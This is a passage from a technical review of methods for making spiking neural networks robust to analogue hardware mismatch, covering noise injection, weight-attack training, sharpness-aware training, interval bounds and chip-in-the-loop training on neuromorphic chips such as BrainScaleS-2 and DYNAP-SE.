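L = L_task + β_rob · KL

where L_task is the ordinary classification loss and β_rob sets how much robustness counts. In the example above, if the first class is correct, the task loss is 0.22. The divergence adds 0.02 at β_rob = 0.1 and 0.10 at β_rob = 0.5. When Büchel and colleagues increased β_rob, the loss on the training data rose but the loss on test data did not rise consistently. They recommend the highest value that still gives good accuracy on validation data.

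Using the task loss for both the attack and the update could undo the learning. Suppose the loss is lowest at w = 1 and the weight is currently 1.2. The attack raises the weight by 0.1 to 1.3, where the loss is higher. A descent step of the same size from there returns the weight to 1.2, so the network learns nothing. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) raises the same difficulty for non-spiking networks and avoids it by calculating a limit on the harm that weight changes can do, instead of searching for the worst change.

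Other methods also avoid this problem. Adversarial block coordinate descent attacks one half of the weights and trains the other half, which makes the attack weaker. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) computes the gradient at the attacked weights but applies it to the clean ones. In the example, the gradient at 1.3 moves the clean weight from 1.2 towards 1, so a single loss does not have to cancel itself out. Büchel and colleagues object that the gradient at the attacked weights need not lead to a flatter region. In their tests at ζ = 0.5, AWP was more accurate than standard training on both spiking tasks, but less accurate than training with the separate robustness loss.

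The attacked weight also depends on the clean one, because the box grows with the weight. For a positive weight, the upper edge of the box is w* = 1.1 · w, so the derivative with respect to w is 1.1 there and 0.9 at the lower edge. Büchel and colleagues keep this factor, which corresponds to (1 + ζξ) in noise injection. They ignore how changing one weight would alter the attack on all the others, because calculating that would take a lot of computation.

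The method is slow because each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through all time steps. Büchel and colleagues estimate that total training time is roughly the original time multiplied by the number of attack steps. Noise injection is faster because its only extra work is drawing random numbers. However, a single attack step was enough to give good results in a non-spiking network that started from pretrained weights.

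### Why chosen errors do more harm than random ones

In the non-spiking clothing classifier, an attack at ζ = 0.1 reduced accuracy to 17.50%, compared with 90.63% after random errors. With attack training at β_rob = 0.1, the same network reached 78.41% under attack and 91.97% without errors.

A single neuron shows where such a gap comes from. If inputs with weights wᵢ spike together, the errors can change the total drive by

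- ζ · Σᵢ |wᵢ| in the worst case within the box
- ζ · √( Σᵢ wᵢ² ) as the standard deviation for random errors.

For the earlier neuron with a threshold of 1 and a drive of 1.2, both expressions give 0.24 at ζ = 0.2 if one synapse supplies the drive. With 100 equal synapses, the random spread falls to 0.024, but the worst case is still 0.24, enough to remove the spike. Spreading the drive over many synapses protects well against random errors but not against this attack. A larger margin above the threshold and less cancellation between excitation and inhibition help against both. Noise injection and attack training therefore favour partly different networks.

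Manufacturing is very unlikely to produce the worst case. The chance that 100 independent errors all have the harmful sign is about one in 10³⁰.

### Results on two spiking tasks

Besides the speech task with six classes, Büchel and colleagues trained recurrent spiking networks to sort heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECGs) into four classes. The networks have about 65,000 trainable parameters, and each neuron's threshold rises after it spikes. The table compares standard training, noise injection, attack training and the last two combined. It gives the mean accuracy over 100 simulated chips and, in brackets, the accuracy of the worst chip.

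| Task and mismatch level | Standard | Noise | Attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, ζ = 0 | 99.07% | 99.25% | 99.10% | 99.07% |
| ECG, ζ = 0.3 | 92.97% (65.30%) | 98.59% (95.30%) | 96.34% (89.33%) | 98.45% (96.49%) |
| ECG, ζ = 0.5 | 76.55% (35.75%) | 94.44% (82.84%) | 86.22% (60.75%) | 94.86% (82.39%) |
| ECG, ζ = 0.7 | 58.67% (29.48%) | 80.00% (37.69%) | 70.07% (39.33%) | 82.02% (50.22%) |
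| Speech, ζ = 0 | 80.86% | 81.33% | 82.48% | 81.52% |
| Speech, ζ = 0.3 | 72.31% (65.40%) | 78.05% (75.45%) | 79.80% (77.54%) | 79.57% (77.98%) |
| Speech, ζ = 0.5 | 57.16% (42.07%) | 67.41% (53.50%) | 73.40% (60.91%) | 72.67% (63.85%) |
| Speech, ζ = 0.7 | 40.70% (24.92%) | 49.19% (30.47%) | 60.23% (45.49%) | 58.03% (32.19%) |

At ζ = 0.5, noise injection beats attack training on ECGs by 8 points on the average chip and 22 on the worst one, but attack training leads on speech by 6 and 7 points. Combining the two comes within a point of the best mean on both tasks at this level, so it is the safer choice for a new task. On ECGs, the combination leads noise injection alone by 0.4 points, but that is about the sampling error with 100 chips, so those two are tied.

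Zendrikov and colleagues measured mismatch of 14% to 30% on DYNAP-SE. At these levels, using a robust method matters more than which one is used. At ζ = 0.3, noise injection alone raises mean accuracy by almost 6 points on each task. Adding the attack raises mean accuracy by another 1.5 points on speech and does not change it on ECGs, but it improves the worst chip's accuracy by 2.5 points on speech and 1.2 points on ECGs.

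The comparison may somewhat favour attack training. Büchel and colleagues used a noise level of 0.3 for all tasks, whereas β_rob varied by task. At ζ = 0.5, the noise-trained networks therefore faced larger errors than in training, and stronger training noise might have narrowed the gap on speech. Dropout, which adds little computation, also performed competitively. At ζ = 0.5 it averaged 69.80% on speech, ahead of noise injection, and 87.56% on ECGs, slightly ahead of attack training alone.

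Both tasks were simulated with errors only in the weights. The experiments did not include rounding, and Büchel and colleagues say it is unclear how the attack would interact with quantisation during training.

The simulated phase-change classifier was a non-spiking 32-layer network for CIFAR-10. Its training started from a pretrained model and used three attack steps. Adding the attack to noise injection consistently improved accuracy during a simulated year of drift. With some settings, the network on simulated hardware was more accurate than a baseline trained without noise and run on an ordinary computer.

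### Flatter loss

Real chips have random errors, but one reason to train against the worst ones is that a network with a low worst-case loss also has a low average loss. At each corner of the box, every weight is off by exactly ζ · |wᵢ| in one direction or the other. The expansion that gave the curvature penalty of noise injection shows that, averaged over all corners, the loss changes by the same penalty as for random Gaussian errors with mismatch level ζ. The worst-case loss is at least as high as this average, so lowering it lowers an upper bound on the average loss under random errors, as long as the approximation holds.

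The worst-case loss can be very high, though. If the loss depends only on the sum of 100 errors of equal size, the worst combination of signs raises it 100 times as much as random signs do on average. Training against the worst case may sacrifice accuracy to protect against combinations that no chip will have, which could be why it does worse on ECGs than training with random noise.

Büchel and colleagues also measured how flat the loss was around each trained network's weights. They moved the weights in random directions, up to twice the typical error at ζ = 0.2, and recorded the loss on test data. A lower average slope means a flatter loss.

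| Task | Standard | AWP | Dropout | Noise | Attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 0.161 | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.019 |
| Speech | 0.270 | 0.139 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.054 |

Attack training flattened the loss on both tasks compared with standard training. Büchel and colleagues write that their approach always found flatter regions than the alternatives, but on ECGs noise injection alone found regions much flatter than the attack alone did, and about as flat as the combination did. The six methods rank in almost the same order by slope as by accuracy at ζ = 0.5, with only neighbours swapping places. This agreement is not independent evidence, because a step in a random direction is itself a simulated mismatch error.

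In a spiking network, a flat loss should mean that few neurons have membrane potentials near the firing threshold. Büchel and colleagues compared a standard network with one trained on both noise and attacks. The second network's membrane potentials were spread more widely, with fewer near the threshold, so a small weight error adds or removes fewer spikes. Because that network was trained on both, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attacks.

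### Sharpness-aware training of spiking networks

Later work on spiking networks mostly uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a one-step weight attack developed to make non-spiking networks more accurate on new data. It moves all the weights along the gradient g of the task loss by

ε = ρ · g / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and ρ is the size of the step. It then computes a second gradient at w + ε and applies it to the clean weights, as AWP does. For small ρ, this amounts to minimising the loss plus ρ · ‖g‖.

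Nicholson (2026), in *Sharpness Aware Surrogate Training for Spiking Neural Networks*, applied SAM to networks that replace the spike with a smooth function even in the forward pass, which makes the loss smooth. Nicholson proves that, under several conditions, training reduces the average squared gradient of this loss to a limit that includes a term proportional to ρ². Learning therefore makes progress in this setting, although the attack and the update use the same loss.

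Such a network has to switch to real spikes when deployed, which lowers accuracy whenever potentials lie near the threshold. On N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits recorded by an event camera, ordinary training gave 96.1% accuracy with smooth spikes and 65.7% with real ones. SAM raised accuracy with real spikes to 94.7% and reduced the share of potentials within 0.2 of the threshold from 4.8% to 2.3%. On hand and arm gestures, it raised accuracy with real spikes from 31.8% to 63.3%.

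Nicholson (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Surrogate Training for On-Sensor Spiking Neural Networks*, also simulated hardware that rounds weights, potentials and leak. With 8-bit weights, accuracy on the digits was 96.9% with SAM and 47.6% without. With 4-bit weights, it was 81.0% and 43.2%. Training with SAM took about twice as long, but giving the baseline the same computing time did not close the gap with real spikes.

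These gains are weak evidence of robustness to mismatch. Most spiking networks already train with real spikes in the forward pass, so they have no comparable gap between training and deployment. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights very little, and the switch to real spikes probably accounts for most of the baseline's loss in that test too. Nicholson's attack was also small. A step of ρ = 0.3, spread evenly over 400,000 weights, moves each by less than 0.0005. Unlike mismatch, the attack had a limit on the total change that did not depend on the size of the individual weights, so training could respond partly by enlarging them. That would not help on a chip where the errors grow in proportion to the weights.

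SAM helped much less in a network trained with real spikes. In *A2SG*, Kang, Kweon and colleagues (2026) applied it to a 16-layer network for CIFAR-10. SAM raised accuracy only from 94.84% to 94.87% and increased the time per epoch from 74 to 140 seconds. Their own method adapts the width of the surrogate gradient and gives larger gradients to neurons with higher potentials. It reached 95.29% accuracy at 85 seconds per epoch and led to a flatter loss landscape.

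Kang and colleagues argue that spiking networks need such help because a narrow surrogate leads training to sharp regions of the loss. If the surrogate is nonzero only within a distance b of the threshold, the curvature in their analysis grows as 1/b². They tested robustness by deleting spikes rather than changing weights, so the benefit of a flatter loss on a mismatched chip is still a prediction.

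### Guarantees from interval bounds

Interval bounds can prove that a network is safe, which a parameter attack can't do because it may miss the most harmful weight change. Büchel and colleagues replace each weight w with the range from w − ζ · |w| to w + ζ · |w| and calculate the resulting range of each membrane potential.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1, only positive weights, and a drive of 1.3. At ζ = 0.1, the drive lies between 1.17 and 1.43, so the neuron certainly fires. With a drive of 1.05, the range is 0.945 to 1.155, so the neuron may or may not fire. The calculation carries both possibilities through all layers and time steps. A classification is certain to be correct if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

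The ranges quickly become much wider than the true ones, for three reasons:

- An uncertain spike counts as anything from 0 to 1, however slightly the potential's range overlaps the threshold. The next potential is then uncertain too, because the neuron may or may not have reset.
- The calculation forgets that uncertain quantities are linked. If one spike adds 0.5 to an output by one route and subtracts 0.5 by another, the true effect is always 0, but the calculated range is −0.5 to 0.5.
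- A weight may take its lowest value in one time step and its highest in the next, although mismatch on a real chip is fixed.

On both spiking tasks, attack training increased the share of test examples with a robustness guarantee, compared with standard training and with noise injection alone, but only for ζ below 0.0005. The weight mismatch on DYNAP-SE is 280 to 600 times that limit. The networks are surely more robust than these bounds can prove, but the bounds don't guarantee robustness on such a chip.

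Gaussian errors make a useful guarantee even harder to obtain, because they have no upper limit. With a standard deviation of ζ · |w|, about a third of the weights lie outside a box of half-width ζ · |w|. To contain all 65,000 weights on most chips, the box would have to reach about five standard deviations in each direction, which at a mismatch level of 0.14 allows each weight to change by up to 70%.

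The same technique can bound the effect of changed inputs. *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) uses it to propagate upper and lower bounds on the membrane potential through the time steps, treating the weights as exact.

For non-spiking networks, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives a formula for the smallest weight change that can alter a network's answer. The formula uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change with the weights. Ordinary spiking networks have no such limit where a spike time jumps, so the formula does not directly apply to them. Neuman and colleagues studied spiking networks with only positive weights, which do have such a limit.

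### Deliberate tampering

Worst-case weight errors become realistic if an attacker chooses them. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, searched for the most harmful bits to flip in the stored weights of a non-spiking 18-layer image classifier. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, whereas 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. *NeuroAttack* (2020) extends the threat to spiking networks. It describes an attack in which malicious circuitry hidden in the chip flips bits in the stored weights when a particular input pattern arrives.

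Attacks on neuromorphic chips are still mostly hypothetical. The survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) describes direct demonstrations on manufactured hardware as limited.

Attack training with a proportional box would also be an uncertain defence against tampering, because flipping a high-order bit can change a small weight by many times its own size, far outside a 10% box. A developer worried about tampering would do better to train against bit flips directly. Büchel and colleagues note that researchers have already tried this in non-spiking networks on digital chips.

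### Weight errors and input attacks

Input attacks make small changes to the data, such as the pixels of an image, to cause a wrong answer. Studies of non-spiking networks suggest that training for robust weights also helps against these attacks:

- *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that SAM alone makes networks more robust to them.
- Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, trained simulated memristive networks with random stuck cells and found the same, even when the share of stuck cells in training was wrong.
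- Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, used a physical phase-change memory chip. Training with weight noise made input attacks less successful, and running the network on the noisy chip reduced their success further.

Training against input attacks does not seem to make networks more robust to weight errors. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, trained non-spiking networks against input attacks and ran them on simulated memristive arrays. On the smaller arrays, hardware errors lowered the accuracy of these networks by 6.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for normally trained ones. On larger arrays, the losses were 10.3 and 6.4 points. Büchel and colleagues found that adding input attacks to AWP generally did not make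 networks more robust to weight errors, except on the speech task.

Flatness may be one link between robustness to weight changes and robustness to input attacks. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) measured how much the loss of non-spiking networks under input attack rises when their weights change, using both random changes and the worst ones found. By either measure, flatter networks, whose loss rose less, withstood input attacks better on new data.

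*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies neurons with potentials close to the threshold as a critical weakness under input attack. Small weight errors flip spikes in the same neurons, so training that moves potentials away from the threshold could help against both. But the two are not equivalent, because an input attack can activate a silent input and can be different for every image, while a weight error has no effect on a silent input and stays the same for all images.

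## Training with the chip in the loop

Noise injection and attack training prepare a network for errors that the developer does not know. A developer who has the chip can instead train the network on that chip's actual errors through chip-in-the-loop training, in which the chip runs the forward pass and a computer calculates the weight updates.

### The cycle on BrainScaleS-2

Cramer and colleagues trained networks on BrainScaleS-2 with surrogate gradients. Each training step has four parts:

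1. The computer sends a batch of input spikes to the chip, and the analogue circuits run the network.
2. The chip records the time of every spike. Converters on the chip also measure the membrane potentials of 256 neurons in parallel, once every 1.7 microseconds.
3. The computer inserts these recordings into a software model of the network and computes the gradient by backpropagation.
4. It updates the weights, rounds them to whole numbers that the chip can store and writes them back.

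The software model consists of ideal LIF neurons. In simplified units, its potential Ũ is

Ũ(t+1) = f( U(t+1), α · Ũ(t) + Ĩ(t) )

where U is the potential measured on the chip and Ĩ is the input current according to the model. The function f returns the measured potential, but the backward pass treats it as if it had returned the model's value. The straight-through estimator for rounded weights works in the same way.

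Suppose the threshold is 1, the model predicts a potential of 1.05, and the chip reaches only 0.96. Without the measurement, the model would count a spike that never happened and carry this mistake into later time steps and layers. With it, the computer records no spike and evaluates the surrogate gradient at 0.96. The model supplies only the quantities that the chip does not report, such as the synaptic currents.

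Rounding in the last step could cancel small updates. The first-spike experiments on the same chip avoid this by keeping a full-precision copy of the weights, as in quantisation-aware training. *Finger Force Decoding from Motor Units Activity on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) describes random rounding as another remedy for DYNAP-SE. A weight of 2.3 becomes 3 with 30% probability and 2 otherwise, so small updates take effect on average.

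### Correcting errors without measuring them

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and should receive a drive of 1.2 from a single synapse. Because of mismatch, the synapse delivers only 80% of its stored weight, and the developer does not know this. Training in software would end at a weight of 1.2, but on the chip that weight would produce a drive of only 0.96, so the neuron would not fire.

With the chip in the loop, the computer uses the measured drive of 0.96. If the loss is half the squared error, the model's gradient is the measured drive minus 1.2. The true gradient is 0.8 times as large, because the synapse is weaker than the model assumes. The two gradients have the same sign and reach zero at the same weight, 1.5. The table uses a learning rate of 0.5.

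| Updates | Stored weight | Drive on the chip | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.06 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.11 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 1.18 | −0.02 |

The wrong derivative changes how fast the weight moves but not its final value. Weights can also compensate for some errors outside the synapse. If a neuron's threshold is 30% too high, making all its input weights 30% larger restores its behaviour, provided the chip can store weights that large. But if the membrane time constant is too short, the effect of early inputs decays too quickly, and no choice of weights can fully correct this. Adjusting the weights can't compensate for temporal noise either.

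Training with the chip in the loop works only if the gradient points in roughly the right direction. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, simulated a non-spiking network with an optical output layer, where manufacturing errors strongly distort the derivatives. Training with the simulated device in the forward pass and an ideal model in the backward pass gave 67.7% accuracy on handwritten digits, no better than ordinary software training, which gave 69.1% on the same device. Accuracy rose to 92.3% when additional networks learned to correct the model used for the gradient.

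### Training from spike times

Measuring every membrane potential takes special converters, which many chips lack. *Fast and energy-efficient neuromorphic deep learning with first-spike times* uses only spike times. The network's answer is the class whose output neuron fires first, and the loss is

L = ln Σₙ exp( −(tₙ − t\*) / s )

where tₙ is the spike time of output neuron n, t\* is that of the correct neuron, and s sets the time scale. With two output neurons that fire together, the loss is 0.69. If the wrong one fires later by 3s, the loss falls to 0.05.

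An exact formula gives the spike time of an LIF neuron for certain ratios of its membrane and synaptic time constants. The formula's derivative with respect to each weight shows how that weight shifts the spike, and depends partly on the delay between an input spike and the output spike. The computer calculates this derivative using the delay recorded on the chip instead of the delay an ideal neuron would have.

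A silent neuron has no spike time and therefore no gradient. If too many neurons in a layer are silent, the training program raises their input weights. Surrogate gradients do not need this workaround, because they can use the membrane potential of a neuron that has not fired.

Göltz, Billaudelle and colleagues (2023) write in *Gradient-based methods for spiking physical systems* that the more precisely a developer can measure the chip's internal state, the less accurate the software model has to be. They compared surrogate gradients with two exact spike-time methods on BrainScaleS-2, and all three reached similar accuracy on the same small task. Surrogate gradients were slightly more accurate, but the experiments used different settings. *DelGrad* extends spike-time training to connection delays as well as weights, again on BrainScaleS-2 and without recording the membrane potential.

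Training can also work with a crude approximation of the spike-time gradient. In a simulation from the first-spike study, the researchers replaced the most complicated part of the gradient formula with a constant. Accuracy on Yin-Yang, a task of assigning points to three regions of a yin-yang symbol, fell from 95.9% to 91.7%.

### Accuracy on the chip and in simulation

The table compares networks trained on the physical chip with networks of the same size trained and tested in software. The image networks have 246 hidden neurons, the spoken-digit networks have 186 recurrent neurons, and the Yin-Yang networks have 120.

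| Task | Method | Physical chip | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Surrogate gradients | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Handwritten digits, with dropout and rotated images | Surrogate gradients | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Images of clothing | Surrogate gradients | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Spoken digits, 20 classes | Surrogate gradients | 76.2% | 71.2% |
| Spoken digits, with shifted input channels | Surrogate gradients | 80.6% | 79.9% |
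| Handwritten digits | First-spike times | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| Yin-Yang | First-spike times | 95.0% | 95.9% |

The chip loses 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on images. Rounding the weights seems to cause little of this loss. When the first-spike researchers simulated 6-bit weights, accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 97.4% to 97.3%, so most of the half-point loss on the chip must have other causes.

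On spoken digits, the chip was five percentage points more accurate than the software. The software network classified all its training recordings correctly and the chip only 96.6% of them, so the software network had overfitted. Cramer and colleagues suggest that the chip's temporal noise made the recordings harder to memorise. Shifting spikes to neighbouring input channels during training, which also reduces overfitting, shrank the gap to 0.7 points, within the variation between training runs.

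Each point in the Yin-Yang dataset has only five inputs, four coordinates and a fixed reference spike, and five synapses were too weak and variable to drive a hidden neuron reliably. The experimenters therefore sent each input through five separate channels, which allowed stronger total weights and averaged out part of the mismatch.

### Parameter variation during training

These accuracies come from a calibrated chip, but some variation remained after calibration. Cramer and colleagues report a firing threshold of 270 mV above the resting potential, with a standard deviation of 15 mV (about 6%). The membrane time constant for the image tasks was 5.7 microseconds with a spread of 5%, while the software model assumed 6.0 microseconds for every neuron.

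To test larger errors, they detuned each neuron's threshold and time constants, with spreads of up to 50%, more than an uncalibrated BrainScaleS-2 would have. The software model still assumed identical neurons. Spreads of up to 30% hardly harmed training. Beyond that, errors on the training images rose gradually, but test accuracy fell only at the largest spread. Some neurons in the badly detuned networks fired without any input because their resting potential was above the threshold.

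Weights trained in software and loaded onto the chip did worse even with the original calibration, and the gap grew much larger as the detuning increased. This shows that the loop corrects errors that ordinary training cannot. The software network wasn't trained for robustness, however, so the experiment doesn't show how the loop compares with noise injection. It also detuned whole neurons without adding variation between individual synapses, whose errors the loop should correct most directly because each synapse has its own weight.

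The first-spike study simulated training with hardware variation on the Yin-Yang dataset. Random differences between the neurons' time constants had no visible effect. Accuracy stayed about the same down to 5-bit weights and fell gradually below that. A shift in the average time constant was more serious. Training that used the recorded spike times tolerated a difference of about 10% to 20% between the real and assumed averages, and did better than training that calculated spike times from the ideal formula. Developers can usually correct such a shift for the whole chip with its shared bias settings.

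### Changes after training

The loop adapts the weights to the chip as it was during training, so later damage can still increase the error. Cramer and colleagues simulated such damage by silencing random hidden neurons in trained networks. With 15% of these neurons silenced, the test error grew by 37% in networks trained without dropout and by 10% in networks trained with 40% dropout.

*Fast and energy-efficient neuromorphic deep learning with first-spike times* simulated ten networks for handwritten digits and changed them after training. The networks tolerated shifts in threshold and time constants much larger than temperature changes normally cause on BrainScaleS-2. Each shift was the same for all neurons, as it would be for a change in temperature. Ageing that changes each neuron differently might be harder to tolerate. After random deletion of 5% of the hidden neurons, at least half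 of the trials still reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with about 97% before.

### ChronoProp: gradients from spike counts

ChronoProp, which Pagkalos and Poirazi published in November 2026, uses even less information than spike times. It needs only each neuron's spike count in successive time bins (10 ms long for audio tasks) and a measurement of how a neuron responds to constant current.

The measurement comes before training. The program drives a neuron with 201 constant currents, one after another, counts the spikes in one bin and fits the function

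f(I) = max( 0, g · (I − θ₀) )

where θ₀ is the current at which the fitted line leaves zero and g is its slope. For the LIF neuron described at the beginning, g = 5 and θ₀ = 0.2 fit well. A current of 0.4 gives one spike in 10 ms, 0.6 gives two and 1.0 gives four.

During training, the network runs as an ordinary spiking network, without interruption between bins. For the backward pass, the program adds up the input spikes of neuron i in bin b:

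aᵢ(b) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · Nⱼ(b)

Here Nⱼ(b) is the number of spikes from input j, and the sum includes recurrent inputs. A brief spike delivers less than a current that lasts the whole bin, so the program divides aᵢ by a constant κ to get the equivalent constant current. With time steps of 0.1 ms and a synaptic time constant of 2 ms, κ is about 4.9, so a weighted sum of 2.9 corresponds to a current of 0.6. The derivative of the neuron's spike count with respect to aᵢ is g/κ if the equivalent current exceeds θ₀, and zero otherwise.

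This slope replaces the surrogate gradient. The loss depends on the spikes the network fired, not on the fitted curve. If an error moves a spike within its bin, the spike count does not change, so neither does the weight update. The drawback is that training cannot use spike timing within a bin.

The backward pass also treats the spike counts from recurrent neurons as constants, so it contains no loop through time. Ordinary backpropagation through time multiplies one derivative per time step around each recurrent loop, and such long products easily vanish or explode. With time steps of 0.1 ms, recurrent ChronoProp networks reached 80.07% accuracy on spoken digits, while networks of the same size trained with backpropagation through time reached 63.60%. With 1 ms steps and no recurrent connections, backpropagation through time was more accurate (73.95% versus 67.46%). It was also more accurate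 on spoken commands at 1 ms, with and without recurrent connections.

### ChronoProp under simulated defects

For the defect tests, Pagkalos and Poirazi used a larger network for spoken digits, with 512 recurrent neurons and 0.1 ms steps. Without errors, ChronoProp reached 92.81% accuracy and backpropagation through time reached 77.16%. Backpropagation through time performs worst in this setting, so they added a stronger control. This was a feedforward version of the network, trained by backpropagation through time with 1 ms steps, and it reached 83.40%.

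Both sets of tests included the defect, but one used networks trained with it and the other used networks trained without errors. The table gives retained accuracy, with the approximate accuracy it implies in brackets.

| Defect | When present | ChronoProp | Backpropagation through time | Feedforward control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane noise of three thresholds | Training and test | 95.9% (89%) | 57.1% (44%) | – |
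| Two-bit weights | Training and test | 93.5% (87%) | 73.1% (56%) | – |
| Four-bit weights | Test only | 91.5% (85%) | 36.4% (28%) | 46.8% (39%) |

The two-bit result is remarkable because each weight can take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. For four-bit weights, the feedforward control is a more informative comparison than the recurrent baseline, which had trained poorly to begin with. ChronoProp is still far ahead of the feedforward control.

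With defects present during training, ChronoProp retained more of its accuracy than the feedforward control wherever the control lost at least 5% of its accuracy, except under the strongest weight noise (30% of the full weight range). Under milder defects, the control did about as well. With defects only at test, ChronoProp retained more than the recurrent baseline at 27 of 29 defect levels. It also retained more than the control at every level of weight noise, but less under strong membrane noise. The recurrent connections may hurt here because they feed the extra spikes caused by membrane noise back into the network.

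Pagkalos and Poirazi call training with the defect present simulated hardware-in-the-loop training, but most of it differs from the cycle on BrainScaleS-2. The weight noise changed with every batch and the final test used 20 new simulated chips, so this was noise injection for a network shared across chips. Only the variation in membrane time constants stayed fixed for each network, as it would on a real chip. With that variation, all three methods were robust up to a spread of 30%, so the result gives no reason to prefer ChronoProp.

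Other details of the comparison favour one method or the other. Backpropagation through time received the exact noisy membrane potentials and every neuron's true time constant, which no real chip would supply so precisely. ChronoProp benefited from dropout and other settings that the researchers had chosen for it by comparing test accuracy in preliminary runs.

ChronoProp has so far been tested only in simulation, and the defect tests left out drift and array-wide electrical effects. Measuring the response curve should be quick. If a chip runs in real time and can drive all its neurons at once, applying 201 currents for 10 ms each takes about two seconds, plus pauses and any repetitions needed to average out noise.

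### One network per chip or one for all

A manufacturer can train every chip in the loop or train one robust network and copy it to all of them. The access to internal signals that each approach requires may settle the choice:

| Approach | Signals needed from each chip | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradients in the loop | All spikes and membrane potentials | Physical BrainScaleS-2 |
| First-spike times in the loop | Spike times | Physical BrainScaleS-2 |
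| ChronoProp in the loop | Spike counts and response curves | Simulation only |
| One shared network | None, but training needs the typical size of the errors | Mostly simulation, with a small test on a physical DYNAP-SE2 |

Training with the chip in the loop has stronger evidence of accuracy on physical chips than training for robustness, as its networks come close to the accuracy of their software versions. Cramer and colleagues consider training for robustness intrinsically limited because one set of weights has to suit many different chips. This is plausible when mismatch is large, but at moderate mismatch, the networks of Büchel and colleagues lost little accuracy when they used the same weights on every simulated chip. None of these experiments compared the two approaches on the same physical chips.

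The time needed to train each chip depends on the chip's speed. BrainScaleS-2 runs about a thousand times faster than biological neurons. In the first-spike study, it classified 10,000 images in 0.94 seconds, including communication with the computer. At that rate, the forward passes for 50 epochs of 60,000 images take about five minutes per chip, so one test station would need about a month for 10,000 chips. DYNAP-SE runs in real time. *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) notes, in discussing a feedback-based learning rule, that recording a given number of milliseconds of activity on it takes exactly that long. If each image lasted 50 ms, the same forward passes would take about 42 hours per chip. A network shared by all the chips needs training only once, even if robust training makes that run ten times slower.

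Starting from software-trained weights can shorten the work on each chip. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) describes an early experiment that did this on the BrainScaleS wafer, the predecessor of BrainScaleS-2. The researchers trained a non-spiking network to recognize handwritten digits, converted it to a spiking one and then tuned its weights in the loop. The chip reached 95% accuracy, compared with 97% for the original network.

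Ageing affects both approaches. Suppose a chip's weights have an original mismatch of ζ = 0.2, and ageing later adds independent errors of 0.1. A shared network then has a combined error of √(0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.22, which is hardly more than it was trained for. A network trained in the loop would have an error of only 0.1 if the loop had fully corrected the original mismatch, but it may not have been trained to tolerate any error. Repeating the loop would fix this, but by then the chip might be in a customer's device, without the training data or a computer to calculate the updates.

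### Moving the weights to a second chip

Weights that fit one chip can be worse than uncorrected weights on another. Suppose a synapse on chip A multiplies its weight by 1 + ε_A, and the loop compensates exactly by storing w/(1 + ε_A). On chip B, the effective weight is

w · (1 + ε_B) / (1 + ε_A) ≈ w · (1 + ε_B − ε_A)

The weight now has the error of chip B plus a correction for an error that chip B does not have. If the two are independent, the combined error has a standard deviation of √2 times the mismatch level, or 0.28 at ζ = 0.2, compared with 0.2 for a weight trained in software. Real training does not correct each synapse exactly, since it only has to make the network's answers right, but the calculation shows why transfer is risky.

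Xu and colleagues found this pattern in their simulated optical networks. The network that reached 92.3% in the loop fell to 58.6% on other devices with errors of the same size, below the 69.1% of the network trained in software without regard to errors. The loss of the network trained in the loop was also almost twice as sharp, so correcting for the wrong device may not be the only cause of the drop.

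They then used sharpness-aware training, the one-step weight attack described in the previous section. In software, without access to the device, it reached 94.1% accuracy, higher than the best ordinary in-the-loop training. With the chip in the loop, it reached 96.1% on the training device and 95.2% on others. Compared with ordinary software training on the same device, accuracy rose by 25 points with sharpness-aware training in software, 23 with the best ordinary in-the-loop training, and 27 with sharpness-aware training in the loop.

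Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of temperature changes after deployment, using a different, non-spiking optical chip. They trained two networks in software for a chip at 22 °C, one with sharpness-aware training and one with ordinary training. On the chip at 20 °C, without temperature control, the first reached 91% accuracy and the second 52%. The optical components are unusually sensitive to temperature, so the difference would probably be smaller on an electronic chip.

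The most direct test for spiking networks would be to train them on one BrainScaleS-2 chip, with and without added weight noise, and then run them with the same weights on another. Neither the surrogate-gradient study nor the first-spike study reports such a transfer.

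## Populations, feedback and noisy neurons

Network design can also reduce the effect of hardware errors, for example by replacing one neuron with a population of p neurons. They all receive the same input, and the next layer uses their average output. If each neuron's output has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error of the average has standard deviation σ/√p.

Errors that the neurons share do not average out. If the errors of any two neurons have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

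σ · √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/p )

which never falls below σ · √ρ, however large the population. The table is for σ = 20%.

| Neurons in the population | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
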